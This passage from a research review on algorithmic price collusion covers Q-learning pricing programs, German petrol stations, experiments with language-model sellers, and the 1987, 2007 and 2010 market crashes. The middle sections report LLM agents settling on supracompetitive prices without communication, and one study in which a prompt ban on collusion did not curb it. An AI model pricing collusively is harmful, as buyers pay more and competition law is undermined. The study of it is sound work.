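Calvano and colleagues had found the same weakness. When they swapped the programs' partners, Δ dropped from 85% to about 20%. But the programs kept learning and recovered most of the gain in less than a tenth of the original time. Other work puts the recovery at about 40,000 rounds, which is still about 14 months at one price every 15 minutes.

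Eschenbaum and colleagues also tested programs that could see only their own previous price, not their rival's. In some markets these programs still learned to charge high prices, and they charged almost the same prices against a rival they had not trained with, because they could no longer learn habits that fitted only one rival. A program that cannot see its rival's price cannot directly punish a price cut, so these high prices may not be collusion by the economists' definition. Eschenbaum and colleagues conclude that the danger lies in companies coordinating how they design their software. For example, pricing specialists across an industry might come to agree on the best design, and their companies' programs would then use similar methods even though each company had trained its own.

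### Recent tests of the threat

In 2026, researchers returned to both questions: whether high prices survive a change of rival, and whether punishment explains them.

In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) let each seller choose a starting program and how fast it would go on learning. The seller could pick a program that had learned to compete, one that had learned to collude but was easy to exploit, or one that colluded and was hard to exploit. The programs then faced unfamiliar rivals for 10,000 rounds, or about three months if prices are set every 15 minutes.

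When sellers had equal costs of 1, Luo and colleagues found two sets of choices that no seller could improve on by switching alone, with profit gains of about 70% and 50%. High prices can therefore emerge within months if the programs are trained beforehand and keep learning. High prices were less common when sellers had less time or started with lower expectations of cooperation. When one seller's costs were 20% lower, collusion largely disappeared because that seller did better by competing. Calvano and colleagues had found a profit gain of 76% with a much larger difference in costs, but their sellers all used the same settings and could not choose a different strategy.

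Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) question the punishment explanation in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*. They repeated the experiment of Calvano and colleagues and saw the same fall and recovery after a forced price cut. Then they switched off the learning and examined what each program would do in other situations. The return to high prices did not show that the programs were using a punishment strategy, because more than one mechanism would have produced it. The programs' responses made price cuts unprofitable only when they were cuts that a seller looking for the best price would not choose. Prices stayed high because the programs never tried the cuts that would have been profitable. Coordination also fell by 80% when the programs changed partners.

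This reading fits a result from the original experiment. In 92% of sessions, the programs returned to their usual prices from every possible starting point, even when both sellers had cut their prices. The high prices are well established in these simulations, but it is now in doubt whether a threat supports them.

Differences between sellers do not always protect buyers. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) finds that collusion can increase when sellers use different pricing technology. Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, show that prices can also rise without collusion when some sellers update their prices faster than others and respond automatically to rivals. A seller gains little from a price cut if a rival's program will match it within minutes.

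### German petrol stations

The best-known evidence from a real market comes from Germany, where petrol stations have had to report every price change in real time since 2013. Drivers can use the data to find cheap fuel, and stations can use it to watch competitors. Pricing software that learns from past sales became widely available there in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied the software's effect on margins, the gap between retail and wholesale prices.

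They had no list of which stations had bought the software, so they inferred it from how each station's prices behaved. Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), in an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, explain the method. They looked for sudden changes in four things:

- how many times a day the station changed its price
- how quickly it responded to competitors' price changes
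- how strongly it responded to changes in the price of crude oil
- how strongly it responded to local weather

For each of these, they found the week when the station's behaviour changed most sharply. They counted the station as an adopter if at least two of the four changes came within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this test, most of them in the summer of 2017, when suppliers were promoting the software.

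Stations that bought the software may have differed from the rest in other ways, such as having better managers. To allow for this, the researchers used the share of each brand's stations that had adopted the software to predict whether a given station would. A brand's head office can make adoption cheaper for its stations, and its decision to do so should have little to do with conditions at any one station. This approach would give misleading results if brands changed other parts of their pricing policy at the same time.

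Adoption raised a station's margin by about 15% on average, but not for stations with no local competitors. Software that simply predicted demand better should have raised their margins too. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them had adopted, by almost 40% compared with markets where none had.

Stations in markets where all had adopted the software became more likely to match a competitor's price cut at once, but no more likely to follow a price increase. The study's 2021 draft, which used an earlier version of the adoption test, also found that margins began to rise only about a year after all the stations in a market had adopted it. This looks like learning, but a year contains only about 35,000 periods of 15 minutes, far fewer than the simulated programs needed when they started with no knowledge. The commercial software trains on historical data, which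 may explain part of the difference.

### Whether the neighbours shared a supplier

The data on German fuel stations did not show which software each station ran. Harrington (2024) notes that stations across Germany widely adopted software from one company, a2i Systems. Two neighbouring stations may therefore have used the same supplier's program, rather than separate programs that learned to avoid a price war. Their situation would then have been closer to that of the landlords who used RealPage. In either case, margins would rise only when both stations adopted pricing software.

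Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence that any software company or petrol brand broke competition rules. They recommend that authorities take a census of the software stations use, which would show whether the effect comes from neighbours with the same algorithm or with different ones. Until then, the study is good evidence that pricing software can weaken competition, but it provides little evidence on whether programs from different suppliers do so.

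### Why this is harder to police than shared software

In the RealPage case, the government had one supplier to sue. When sellers' programs learn separately, there may be no common supplier and no agreement. Clark and Ershov point out that a seller that adopts pricing software on its own does not break competition law in most countries, even if prices rise as a result.

The law targets communication partly because nobody can inspect the pricing rule in a person's head. A program's rule is in its code, so Clark and Ershov, like Calvano and colleagues, suggest that authorities could test algorithms in simulated markets. An algorithm that responded to a competitor's price cut with a punishing cut of its own would fail such a test. In 2018, Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government, proposed that if evidence of harm grew, companies would have to prove that their algorithms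 had not contributed to an infringement, and outside software experts could be liable for their part in one.

The recent findings make such tests harder to design. A program may keep prices high with one rival and compete fiercely with another, so a test against a standard opponent could give a false positive or a false negative. If Lopes de Moraes and De Losso are right, a test that looks for punishment may also detect that pattern when punishment isn't the reason prices are high.

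A realistic test would need the program of every seller in a market, including its current settings and what it has learned so far. No seller has its competitors' programs, and sellers that pooled them for a joint test might attract the attention of competition authorities. An authority that could demand the software from every seller could run the test, but it would have to repeat it as the programs kept learning.

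Some newer proposals don't require reconstructing the whole market. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes a definition of non-collusion that a regulator could apply to one seller at a time. The definition is based on regret, the extra profit that a seller could have earned in hindsight by pricing differently. In the market of Calvano and colleagues, a seller that held its price at 1.78 could have earned about 10% more per period by charging 1.60, if its rival had still charged 1.78. A seller with persistently high regret is either running a poor algorithm or following a collusive strategy, and a regulator could act without deciding which. The regulator would still need good data on how customers respond to prices.

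Luo and colleagues suggest watching how much programs change when they first interact. Programs that had trained together reached profit gains above 80% with little or no further learning, while those that had not trained together had to adapt. Immediate cooperation between two competitors' programs may therefore be a sign that the companies coordinated beforehand, which existing law can address.

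An authority that found a problem would also have trouble fixing it. Making one seller replace its program should disrupt the high prices, since programs lose most of their coordination when they change partners. But if the new program keeps learning, prices may rise again, as they did when Calvano and colleagues gave programs new partners. Each seller can change only its own program, and has little reason to if it earns more than it would under competition.

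## Language models as sellers in single-model and mixed markets

The Q-learning programs in Calvano and colleagues' simulated market typically needed about 850,000 periods of trial and error to settle on high prices. Language models can skip this trial and error because they have learned from text how sellers compete. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two of them in the same market, and prices rose above the competitive level within 300 periods.

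### How wording changed the price

Each period, an agent received its cost, the last 100 periods of both sellers' prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written for itself. It was not told the demand formula or that its competitor was a program, and the two sellers could not communicate. Fish and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4 because it was the only one of the five models they tried that found the best price for a lone seller in every run.

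Every agent received an instruction to maximise long-run profit, followed by one of two endings. The first ending was an instruction not to take actions that "undermine profitability". The second was a suggestion to try risky or aggressive options, with a reminder that a seller who charges less than a competitor usually sells more. In 21 runs with each ending, prices were above the competitive price of 1.47. The first ending brought profits close to the monopoly level, and prices sometimes passed the monopoly price of 1.92. The second produced an average price of about 1.69.

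The second ending differed from the first only in emphasis and gave agents no new information. When asked directly, agents with the first ending also answered, 20 times out of 20, that undercutting would sell more.

Fish and colleagues then tested whether the agents kept prices high to avoid a price war. They rewound finished runs and replaced an agent's notes with a single sentence. A sentence about avoiding a price war raised the agent's next price by 0.039 on average, while one about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. The notes therefore influence prices, but the effect is small compared with the 0.45 gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. The agents also retaliated only mildly. With the first ending, a rival's price cut of 0.10 was associated with the agent cutting its own price by about 0.01 in the next period, which would hardly deter undercutting. Fear of a price war probably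 explains only part of the high prices.

The result still held in February 2026, when two sellers running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with the first ending charged 1.79 on average. Their profit gain was about 43%, on a scale where 0% is the competitive profit and 100% is the monopoly profit.

Fish and colleagues also paired a seller that had the first ending with one that had the second. Both charged more than the competitive price, but the seller with the undercutting advice charged less than its rival and earned more.

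### Four models in one market

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested markets where four sellers ran on different companies' models. Having four sellers lowers the competitive price to 1.33 and raises the monopoly price to 2.05. The models were each developer's cheapest: Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek's Flash. Lee turned off step-by-step reasoning or set it to the minimum.

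All sellers had the same instructions, a shortened version of Fish and colleagues' first prompt. They could not communicate, and each saw the last 20 periods and its own short notes. Lee ran every single-model market, every mixture of two sellers on one model and two on another, and a market with one seller per model. Each of these 11 markets had 20 runs of 200 periods. The table gives averages over the last 50 periods. A run counts as settled if at most five of those periods contained a price change.

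| Sellers | Profit gain | Price | Runs that settled (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | 1.82 | 14 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 35% | 2.06 | 1 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 | 16 |
| Two Claude, two GPT | −4% | 1.55 | 3 |
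| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | −11% | 1.55 | 2 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 | 5 |

Profit gain can be low even when prices are high. The four GPT sellers' prices drifted well above the monopoly price, so the sellers lost customers and buyers paid more than a cartel would have charged. In four of the Gemini runs, all the sellers kept their opening price of 3.00 and earned less than half the competitive profit.

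Mixing models did not by itself reduce collusion. The profit gain averaged 31% across all the mixed markets and 40% across the single-model ones, a difference that chance could easily produce. Only the market with one seller per model was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. After a correction for testing seven mixtures, that difference remained significant on one of Lee's two statistical tests and narrowly missed significance on the other.

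It is also unclear whether variety caused the drop, because the market with one seller from each model included GPT, and markets with GPT generally did badly. Among the other three models, mixed pairs averaged 66% and single-model markets averaged 58%. A market with one seller from each of those three would have shown whether variety lowers prices without GPT, but Lee did not run one.

### One model can set the price or keep it moving

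Gemini sellers opened at 3.00 in every run and Claude sellers at 2.50. Sellers then cut their prices for about 30 periods, after which Gemini and Claude sellers almost stopped changing theirs, and the price at that point usually lasted. Lee concludes that Gemini raised the price level in its markets because its prices were the highest both at the start and when it stopped cutting them. A market with two DeepSeek and two Gemini sellers had a 73% profit gain, compared with 24% in a market with only DeepSeek sellers.

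When DeepSeek sellers competed with Claude instead of Gemini, they brought the price down to 1.56. In the first 30 periods, DeepSeek sellers responded to 63% of new undercuts by cutting their own prices.

The explanation fits these results, but Lee did not test it by changing an opening price. DeepSeek's average opening price, 2.74, was higher than Claude's, so a high opening price is not enough. Running the same markets with Gemini forced to open at 2.50 would show how much its opening price matters.

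Prices usually settled in markets without GPT sellers (102 of 120 runs) but rarely in markets with them (11 of 100). GPT sellers kept moving slightly towards their rivals' prices and the rivals reacted, so prices kept changing. Prices failed to settle in 15 of 20 runs even in the market with one seller per model, where only one of the four sellers ran on GPT, compared with two in the markets that paired GPT with another model.

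### Why the price leader earned less

In the market with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek charged 1.79. Lee's demand formula gives the effect of such a gap on each seller's profit. Sales are measured as a share of all potential customers, and each item costs 1 to supply.

| Seller | Price | Margin per item | Sales | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 1.85 | 0.85 | 0.196 | 0.167 |
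| DeepSeek | 1.79 | 0.79 | 0.250 | 0.197 |

DeepSeek's margin is 7% lower than Gemini's, but it sells 27% more, so it earns 18% more profit. Gemini still earns twice the competitive profit of 0.082. It gains by keeping its price high, but its followers gain more, a pattern economists call price leadership.

The gap lasts only if the leader doesn't cut its price to close it. A Gemini seller that matched 1.79 would earn 0.187 if nobody else reacted. But after the first 30 periods, Gemini sellers cut their price following only 22% of new undercuts.

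In the two-model markets, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude earned more than Gemini, and all three earned more than GPT. In the market with one of each, the profit gain was 16% for Claude, 12% for DeepSeek, 9% for Gemini and −29% for GPT. Lee points out that this is a problem for liability rules, because a regulator looking for the seller that raised the price would find the one that gained least among the three models that colluded, while the seller that gained most was a follower.

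### Differences in patience, data and size

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, reached the seemingly opposite conclusion that differences between sellers weaken collusion. Their sellers ran on a 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek built on Alibaba's Qwen. Most markets had two sellers, with ten runs of up to 1,000 periods per setting.

They started from a standard argument about patience. Let C be a seller's profit per period when both charge a high price, D its profit in the period when it undercuts, and N its profit under competition. Suppose that the rival answers an undercut by charging the competitive price for good. Cooperating is then worthwhile only if the seller's discount factor δ, the weight it gives to future profit, satisfies

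δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − N).

In the two-seller market at a price of 1.80, C is about 0.327, N is 0.223 and the best undercut earns about 0.364, so δ has to be at least 0.26. If the rival notices an undercut only with probability ρ, the condition becomes

δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − C + ρ(C − N)).

The threshold rises to 0.42 when the rival notices half of the undercuts, and to 1 when it never notices. Collusion should therefore be harder for sellers that differ in patience or in access to data, because each must meet its own threshold.

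Keppo and colleagues set patience by writing a discount factor into each prompt. The results moved in the predicted direction:

| Two sellers | Average price | Above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient (δ = 0.95) | 1.80 | 22% |
| Both interested only in today's profit (δ = 0) | 1.47 | 0% |
| One of each | 1.62 | 10% |
| Both patient, one cannot see its rival's past prices | 1.58 | 7% |
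| Both patient, one on a 14-billion-parameter model | 1.78 | 21% |

The theory predicts the direction of the effects but not their size. A seller that considers only today's profit should always undercut, so threats of punishment can't explain why the mixed pair still charged 10% more than the competitive price.

A patient language model paired with a Q-learning program never reached a stable high price. Prices ended 2% above the competitive level when the program had stopped learning and 8% above when it was still learning.

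Keppo and colleagues also report that collusion weakens as sellers are added, but they measured every market against the competitive price for two sellers, even though the competitive price falls as sellers join. The last column instead uses the competitive price that the demand formula gives for each number of sellers.

| Patient sellers | Price | Above the competitive price, as reported | Above the competitive price for that number of sellers |
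|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 22% | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 36% | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 3% | 15% |

Five sellers never settled on a common price, but they still charged noticeably more than the competitive price. Adding competitors helped buyers less than the reported percentages suggest.

### Where the two studies agree and conflict

Keppo and colleagues mostly gave copies of one model different goals or information, while Lee gave different models the same goals and information. Their main conclusions are therefore compatible, and both found that sellers running on different models can collude. Neither study tested sellers that differ in model, goals and information at once, as real competitors will.

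They also agree that one participant can keep a market from settling, the Q-learning program in one study and GPT-5 nano in the other.

The two studies differ on who profits from leading. In an example run that Keppo and colleagues describe, the 32-billion-parameter model held its price steady and wrote about avoiding price wars, while the smaller model experimented and gradually followed. Once the smaller model had committed to a price of 1.80 or more, the larger one dropped to 1.75. At prices of 1.75 and 1.80, the demand formula gives the larger model about 15% more profit. In Lee's study, the leader ended up with a higher price than its followers and earned less. In both cases, the seller with the slightly lower final price gained more, regardless of which one had established the high price. Keppo and colleagues identified the leader from a single run and the written reasoning in it, so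 their evidence on this point is thin.

Studies of patience also got different results, but they used different models and instructions of different strength. Fish and colleagues added a sentence saying that profit received sooner is always preferable to profit received later. The average price barely changed, from 1.689 to 1.685, though the agents' notes mentioned price wars more often. Keppo and colleagues brought prices down to the competitive level with an explicit discount factor of zero, a much stronger instruction than a mild preference for early profit.

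### Telling sellers not to collude

Keppo and colleagues repeated their main tests on OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, with five runs per setting. Two patient sellers charged 2.31, well above the monopoly price. Prices fell to 2.00 when the sellers differed in patience and to 2.09 when they had different access to data. Differences between the sellers weakened collusion in this model too, but both prices were still above the monopoly level.

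A simple instruction to avoid collusion had a far larger effect, lowering the two patient sellers' prices to 1.04, barely above cost. Each seller then earns about a tenth of its competitive profit, so the instruction did not restore normal competition, and few firms would choose it voluntarily. The effect was weaker when only one seller could see its rival's prices, with sellers charging 1.44, close to the competitive level.

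*Institutional AI* (2026) tested a written ban on collusion in a market where pairs of sellers chose how much to produce instead of what to charge. The sellers ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in same-model and mixed pairs. According to Lee's summary, the ban in the prompt did not reduce collusion, but outside enforcement did. Mixed pairs colluded about as much as pairs of copies. The market, the costs and some of the models differed from those of Keppo and colleagues, so the two experiments don't show which difference mattered. Still, a firm cannot assume that a ban in the prompt will work.

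### Nine models among their own copies

Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, show that models differ widely when all the sellers are copies of the same model. They tested nine models in markets with two sellers, and eight of those models in markets with three, over 300 rounds. Each seller saw only the previous round's prices and its own total profit. The profit gains below are averages across two prompts, one of which mentioned that a lower price may increase sales.

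| Model | Two sellers | Three sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 36% |
| GPT-5 | 56% | 27% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 19% |
| Mistral 7B | 18% | 10% |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | −30% | −55% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | −82% | −68% |
| Gemma 9B | −89% | not tested |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | −113% | −59% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −220% | −157% |

Negative figures mean that sellers earned less than under competition. In the three-seller market, Llama sellers charged less than their costs.

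The two-seller column probably overstates collusion. Lee and Park give 0.183 as the competitive profit and 0.316 as the monopoly profit, but the standard demand formula for their market gives 0.223 and 0.337. This would explain why Sonnet averaged 104% with one prompt, which should be impossible because two sellers cannot together earn more than a monopolist. If the scores were calculated from the stated profits, the correct figures are about 79% for Sonnet, 30% for GPT-5 and 8% for Haiku, and Mistral's is below zero. The three-seller benchmarks are consistent with the formula. On the corrected figures, Sonnet is the only one of the three commercial models for which a third seller clearly weakened collusion.

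Four copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 had a profit gain of 79% in Lee's experiment, against 19% for three copies in Lee and Park's. A fourth seller should make collusion harder, so the difference more likely comes from the set-up. Lee's agents saw 20 past periods and kept notes. Lee also measured only the last 50 periods, after prices had usually settled, whereas Lee and Park averaged all the rounds.

Their Haiku results also varied widely with the prompt. With two sellers, the profit gain was 72% with the plain prompt and 2% with the prompt that mentioned lower prices. With three sellers, it was 2% with the plain prompt and 35% with the other. Each figure comes from only three runs, so much of this variation could be chance.

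### From laboratory sellers to real firms

A developer that tested only copies of its own model in Lee's market could have underestimated or overestimated the profit gain its sellers would reach in mixed markets. DeepSeek would have measured a gain of 24%, but its sellers reached 87% alongside Gemini. Anthropic would have measured 79%, but Claude sellers reached only 27% alongside DeepSeek and 16% in the market with one seller of each model. Averaging the single-model results would not have predicted the mixed ones, since Gemini and Claude together colluded more than either did among copies.

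Lee's tests, like the earlier tests of mixed groups, needed no help from the developers. The results may not hold over time. Lee collected the data in two batches on consecutive days, and the profit gain in the market with Gemini and GPT was 5% in the first batch and 65% in the second. The other markets were more consistent, and one large difference among 11 markets could be due to chance. But developers can also change the model behind an interface without telling users.

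The larger difference between these experiments and real markets is in the instructions, since every seller in Lee's market had the same prompt. Competing firms also have a legal reason to keep their prompts private. Fish and colleagues cite a law firm that advises clients not to publish anything about their pricing tools, because regulators could treat such a publication as a signal to competitors.

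Firms will also choose their instructions partly by which earn the most. If a firm's competitor used Fish and colleagues' first ending, the firm could earn more than that competitor by adopting the second. If both did so, prices would fall but stay above the competitive level. But a firm that noticed its agent keeping prices profitably high would have little reason to change the prompt. None of these experiments let the sellers' owners revise their instructions after seeing the results, so they can't show which tendency would be stronger.

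How a firm deploys a language model matters, as well as its choice of model and prompt. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) reports that language models often recognise high prices as profitable, but that deployment decisions affect how stable coordination is. It concludes that an authority auditing such agents would have to examine those decisions too.

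## Alike and unlike trading programs in the market breaks of 1987, 2007 and 2010

Long before language models could set prices, automated traders together did damage in three well-documented episodes: the US stock market crashes of October 1987 and May 2010, and the sudden losses of computer-driven hedge funds in August 2007, when the wider market at first hardly moved. In 1987 and 2007, many investors followed similar rules or held similar positions, much like copies of one model. In 2010, programs of different kinds reacted to one another, much like agents from rival developers. Each episode had some elements of both patterns.

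### October 1987: one selling rule with too many users

Portfolio insurance was a technique for limiting a pension fund's losses in a falling stock market while letting it gain in a rising one. A computer model calculated how to split the fund between stocks and cash at each level of the market, with less in stocks when prices fell and more when they rose. Most insurers sold index futures, contracts whose value follows a stock index, rather than the stocks themselves, because futures were quicker and cheaper to trade.

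A firm called LOR and its imitators sold portfolio insurance to too many investors, a former member of the government's investigating staff recalls in *Investigating the 1987 Stock Market Crash* (stories.finance). The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), chaired by Nicholas Brady, estimated that the technique covered $60 billion to $90 billion of stocks. The amount had more than quadrupled during 1987. Portfolio insurance also helped push prices up before the crash, because fund managers who expected to get out quickly felt safe holding more stock.

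A single fund could sell in this way without moving the market. A typical model called for selling more than 20% of a portfolio after a 10% fall, or roughly 2% for each 1%. With $60 billion insured, every 1% fall therefore called for about $1.2 billion of sales. Suppose that those sales push prices down by a further f%. That fall calls for more sales, and so on, so the total fall in per cent is

1 + f + f² + f³ + … = 1/(1 − f).

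The value of f grows with the amount insured. If f is 0.2, the total fall is 1.25%. If the amount insured then quadruples, f becomes 0.8 and the total fall is 5%. If f reaches 1, the fall continues until other buyers step in. These values are invented, but they show why a test on prices from years when few funds used the technique would have revealed nothing wrong.

The 1987 decline began on 14 October with news of a larger trade deficit than markets expected and of a bill in Congress that would make company takeovers less attractive. By Friday's close the market was down about 10%. Under their models, portfolio insurers needed to sell at least $12 billion, but they had sold less than $4 billion. One client learned over the weekend that under its model it should sell 70% of its remaining stocks. Other traders could predict these sales, so some sold first, hoping to buy back at lower prices.

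The table's futures sales figures come from the Task Force and exclude the exchange's own dealers. The Dow, an index of 30 large companies, stood above 2,500 when the week began.

| Day | Insurers' futures sales | Share of all such sales | Change in the Dow (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wednesday 14 October | $0.5 billion | 14% | −95 |
| Thursday 15 October | $1.0 billion | 19% | −57 |
| Friday 16 October | $2.1 billion | 26% | −108 |
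| Monday 19 October | $4.0 billion | 43% | −508 |
| Tuesday 20 October | $2.8 billion | 38% | +102 |

Monday's fall was 22.6%, far worse than either day of the 1929 crash. Three portfolio insurers sold $2.8 billion of futures that day. Arbitrageurs, who profit from gaps between related prices, bought the cheap futures and sold the matching stocks, which spread the selling from Chicago's futures market to the New York Stock Exchange. In the afternoon the exchange's order system could not keep up and many arbitrageurs withdrew. Prices in the two markets diverged, and futures ended the day down 29%. The insurers had still sold only a small part of the $20 billion to $30 billion that the Task Force estimated their formulas required in all.

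On Tuesday morning the Federal Reserve promised to keep money flowing to the financial system. Prices rose, then collapsed again. At 12:15 p.m. the futures exchange suspended trading, which stopped most of the portfolio insurers from selling, and the Dow gained 125 points in 45 minutes. When futures reopened, the insurers resumed selling and the Dow lost almost 100 points in half an hour. The market began a lasting recovery only when large companies announced that they would buy back their own shares.

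In another official inquiry, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC, 1988), which regulates US futures markets, doubted that the insurers caused the crash. It argued that the theory of a self-feeding cascade relied on assumptions that might not match how people traded. It thought that such selling could briefly push futures and stock prices out of line with each other, but that this followed from a change in what investors believed stocks were worth.

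Some evidence supports the CFTC's account. The Dow settled between 1,900 and 2,000 after the crash, so most of the loss lasted, whereas a purely mechanical fall should have reversed. The insurers also made less than a tenth of Monday's sales on the New York Stock Exchange. But the Dow had first fallen about 200 points below the level where it settled, and on Tuesday prices rose when the halt shut the insurers out and fell when they returned. The news probably accounts for much of the decline, and the insurers for much of its speed and depth.

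### August 2007: many funds in the same positions

The funds that lost money in August 2007 were supposed to be immune to falling markets. They used computer models to buy shares that looked cheap and to "short" an equal value of shares that looked expensive, borrowing and selling them in the hope of buying them back later for less. If the whole market rose or fell, gains on one half would offset losses on the other.

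In the week of 6 August, some of the most consistently profitable of these funds lost heavily. Goldman Sachs's finance chief announced that its main fund of this kind had lost 27% since the start of the year and spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row" (Dowd, Cotter and colleagues, 2008, *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*). Under the usual bell curve, even one such day should practically never occur, so several in a row meant that the risk model was wrong.

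The funds kept their trades secret. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, therefore simulated a simple strategy of the same type on almost all US shares. Each day it buys the shares that did worse than average the day before and shorts those that did better. The weight on share i is

ωᵢ = −(Rᵢ − Rₘ)/N,

where Rᵢ is the share's return on the previous day, Rₘ is the average return and N is the number of shares. The weights add up to zero, so the two halves balance. The strategy normally makes a small profit, because part of a day's unusual movement tends to reverse. It loses money when shares keep moving the same way, as they do while someone sells off a large portfolio over several days. That makes it a useful detector of forced selling.

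The results depend heavily on borrowing. Under the ordinary US rules, an investor needed $100 million of capital to hold $100 million of shares and short another $100 million. Professional traders could hold the same positions with $25 million, a ratio of 8 to 1, which made each gain or loss four times as large relative to their capital.

| Date | Ordinary return | Return at 8 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
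| Tuesday 7 August | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 August | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 August | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 August | +5.92% | +23.67% |

Even the ordinary three-day loss of 6.85% was 7.6 standard deviations from normal, yet the S&P 500 index of large companies rose on the Tuesday and the Wednesday.

Khandani and Lo infer that one or more large funds quickly closed out positions, perhaps to cover losses on mortgage investments. Their sales pushed down the prices of shares they owned, and their purchases pushed up the prices of shares they had shorted. Other funds with similar positions lost money, and many of them cut their positions too, which spread the losses further. Prices rebounded once the selling stopped.

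Although cutting positions was prudent for each fund, it was costly for all of them. A fund with 8-to-1 leverage and positions of constant size would have lost about 4% over the four days, adding up its daily results. It would have lost about 10% if it had halved its positions before Thursday's opening, and 16% if it had sold everything by then. If it had held on through Thursday and then sold, just before the rebound, it would have lost 27%. Many funds had to cut their positions because their lenders limited their borrowing.

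Competition had led the funds to borrow so much. Before trading costs, the simulated strategy earned an average of 1.38% a day in 1995 and 0.13% in 2007. As profits shrank, funds borrowed more to keep their returns up, and by 2007 the strategy needed a leverage ratio of almost 9 to 1 to earn what it had in 1998. A manager who borrowed less than rivals risked losing investors to them.

The funds held similar positions partly because they had studied the same historical data and found the same patterns. Many also measured risk with the same commercial software, from suppliers such as MSCI/BARRA. Khandani and Lo give an absurd example in which many large funds buy every share with an odd identification number and short every share with an even one. If one fund closed its positions quickly, all the others would lose money, however good or bad the rule was, because so many funds shared it.

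All of this is inference, because Khandani and Lo had no access to the funds' trades or their lenders' records. They call their explanation tentative and say they cannot tell whether the first sale was forced or voluntary. *WARNING* (2010), a paper on the limits of mathematical finance, calls the explanation plausible but not purely quantitative. The strongest evidence for it is the rebound, which a lasting change in the value of the shares would not have produced. The losses were also worst in the shares of medium-sized companies, where such funds had the most reason to trade.

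Other work supports the idea of a crowd. Kane and Enos (2008), in *The Black Swan in Quantitative Equity*, found that portfolios which traded on different time scales, and normally had little to do with one another, moved together that week with correlations above 80%. They attribute this to a rapid reduction in holdings and call the danger "crowd risk". A later study by Khandani and Lo using transaction records, also called *What happened to the quants in August 2007?*, traced the start to July and timed two bursts of selling to within minutes, on the mornings of 1 and 6 August. It also found that traders who normally stand ready to buy and sell began withdrawing their money on 8 August.

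### 6 May 2010: different programs, each following its own rule

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010 the Dow fell by nearly 1,000 points, briefly erasing $1 trillion in market value, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). Prices recovered almost completely within about half an hour. The CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, published a joint account of the crash that October.

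Markets were already nervous about European debt, and by mid-afternoon sellers had trouble finding buyers, as a CFTC commissioner explained in a statement on the joint report (Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*). An investment firm then set out to sell 75,000 "E-mini" contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500, to protect its shares against a fall. They were worth over $4 billion. The firm gave the job to a program that sold 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. The fall then developed in five steps:

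1. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds and rarely hold anything for long, bought many of the first contracts.
2. They soon wanted to sell again and mostly found one another. At the peak they traded 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds, according to the regulators' joint report.
3. This raised the trading volume, so the selling program sold faster.
4. Buyers withdrew. By 2:45 p.m. the standing orders to buy SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, had dropped to a quarter of their morning level, as FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports.
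5. Traders in shares saw the futures falling away from their own prices and stepped back. Firms that usually fill small investors' orders themselves began sending some of them to the exchanges instead, as Daly, in *The Telltale Trade*, describes.

No single rule in this chain was unreasonable. Selling a fixed share of volume is meant to keep a large order from overwhelming the market, on the assumption that high volume means many buyers. That assumption failed when the fast traders traded with one another. If 20,000 contracts change hands in a minute, a program set to sell 9% of volume sells 1,800 in the next. If the fast traders then pass contracts around until volume reaches 60,000, it sells 5,400, even though there are no new buyers.

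In *The Flash Crash* (2017), Kirilenko, Kyle, Samadi and Tuzun studied transaction records and found that the fast traders' pattern of trading did not change as prices fell. A firm that had checked its program's behaviour on ordinary days would have seen much the same behaviour during the crash.

At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Selling eased, buyers returned, and first the E-mini and then SPY began to recover.

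### How much did the selling program and the false orders matter?

FOW's figures allow a rough estimate of how much the selling program contributed. Between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., investors who wanted to reduce their holdings sold about 80,000 contracts more than they bought. Investors who wanted to own more bought about 50,000, which left about 30,000 with short-term traders who did not want to keep them. The program accounted for about 35,000 of the 80,000. Without it, the other sellers' 45,000 contracts would have roughly matched the buyers' 50,000.

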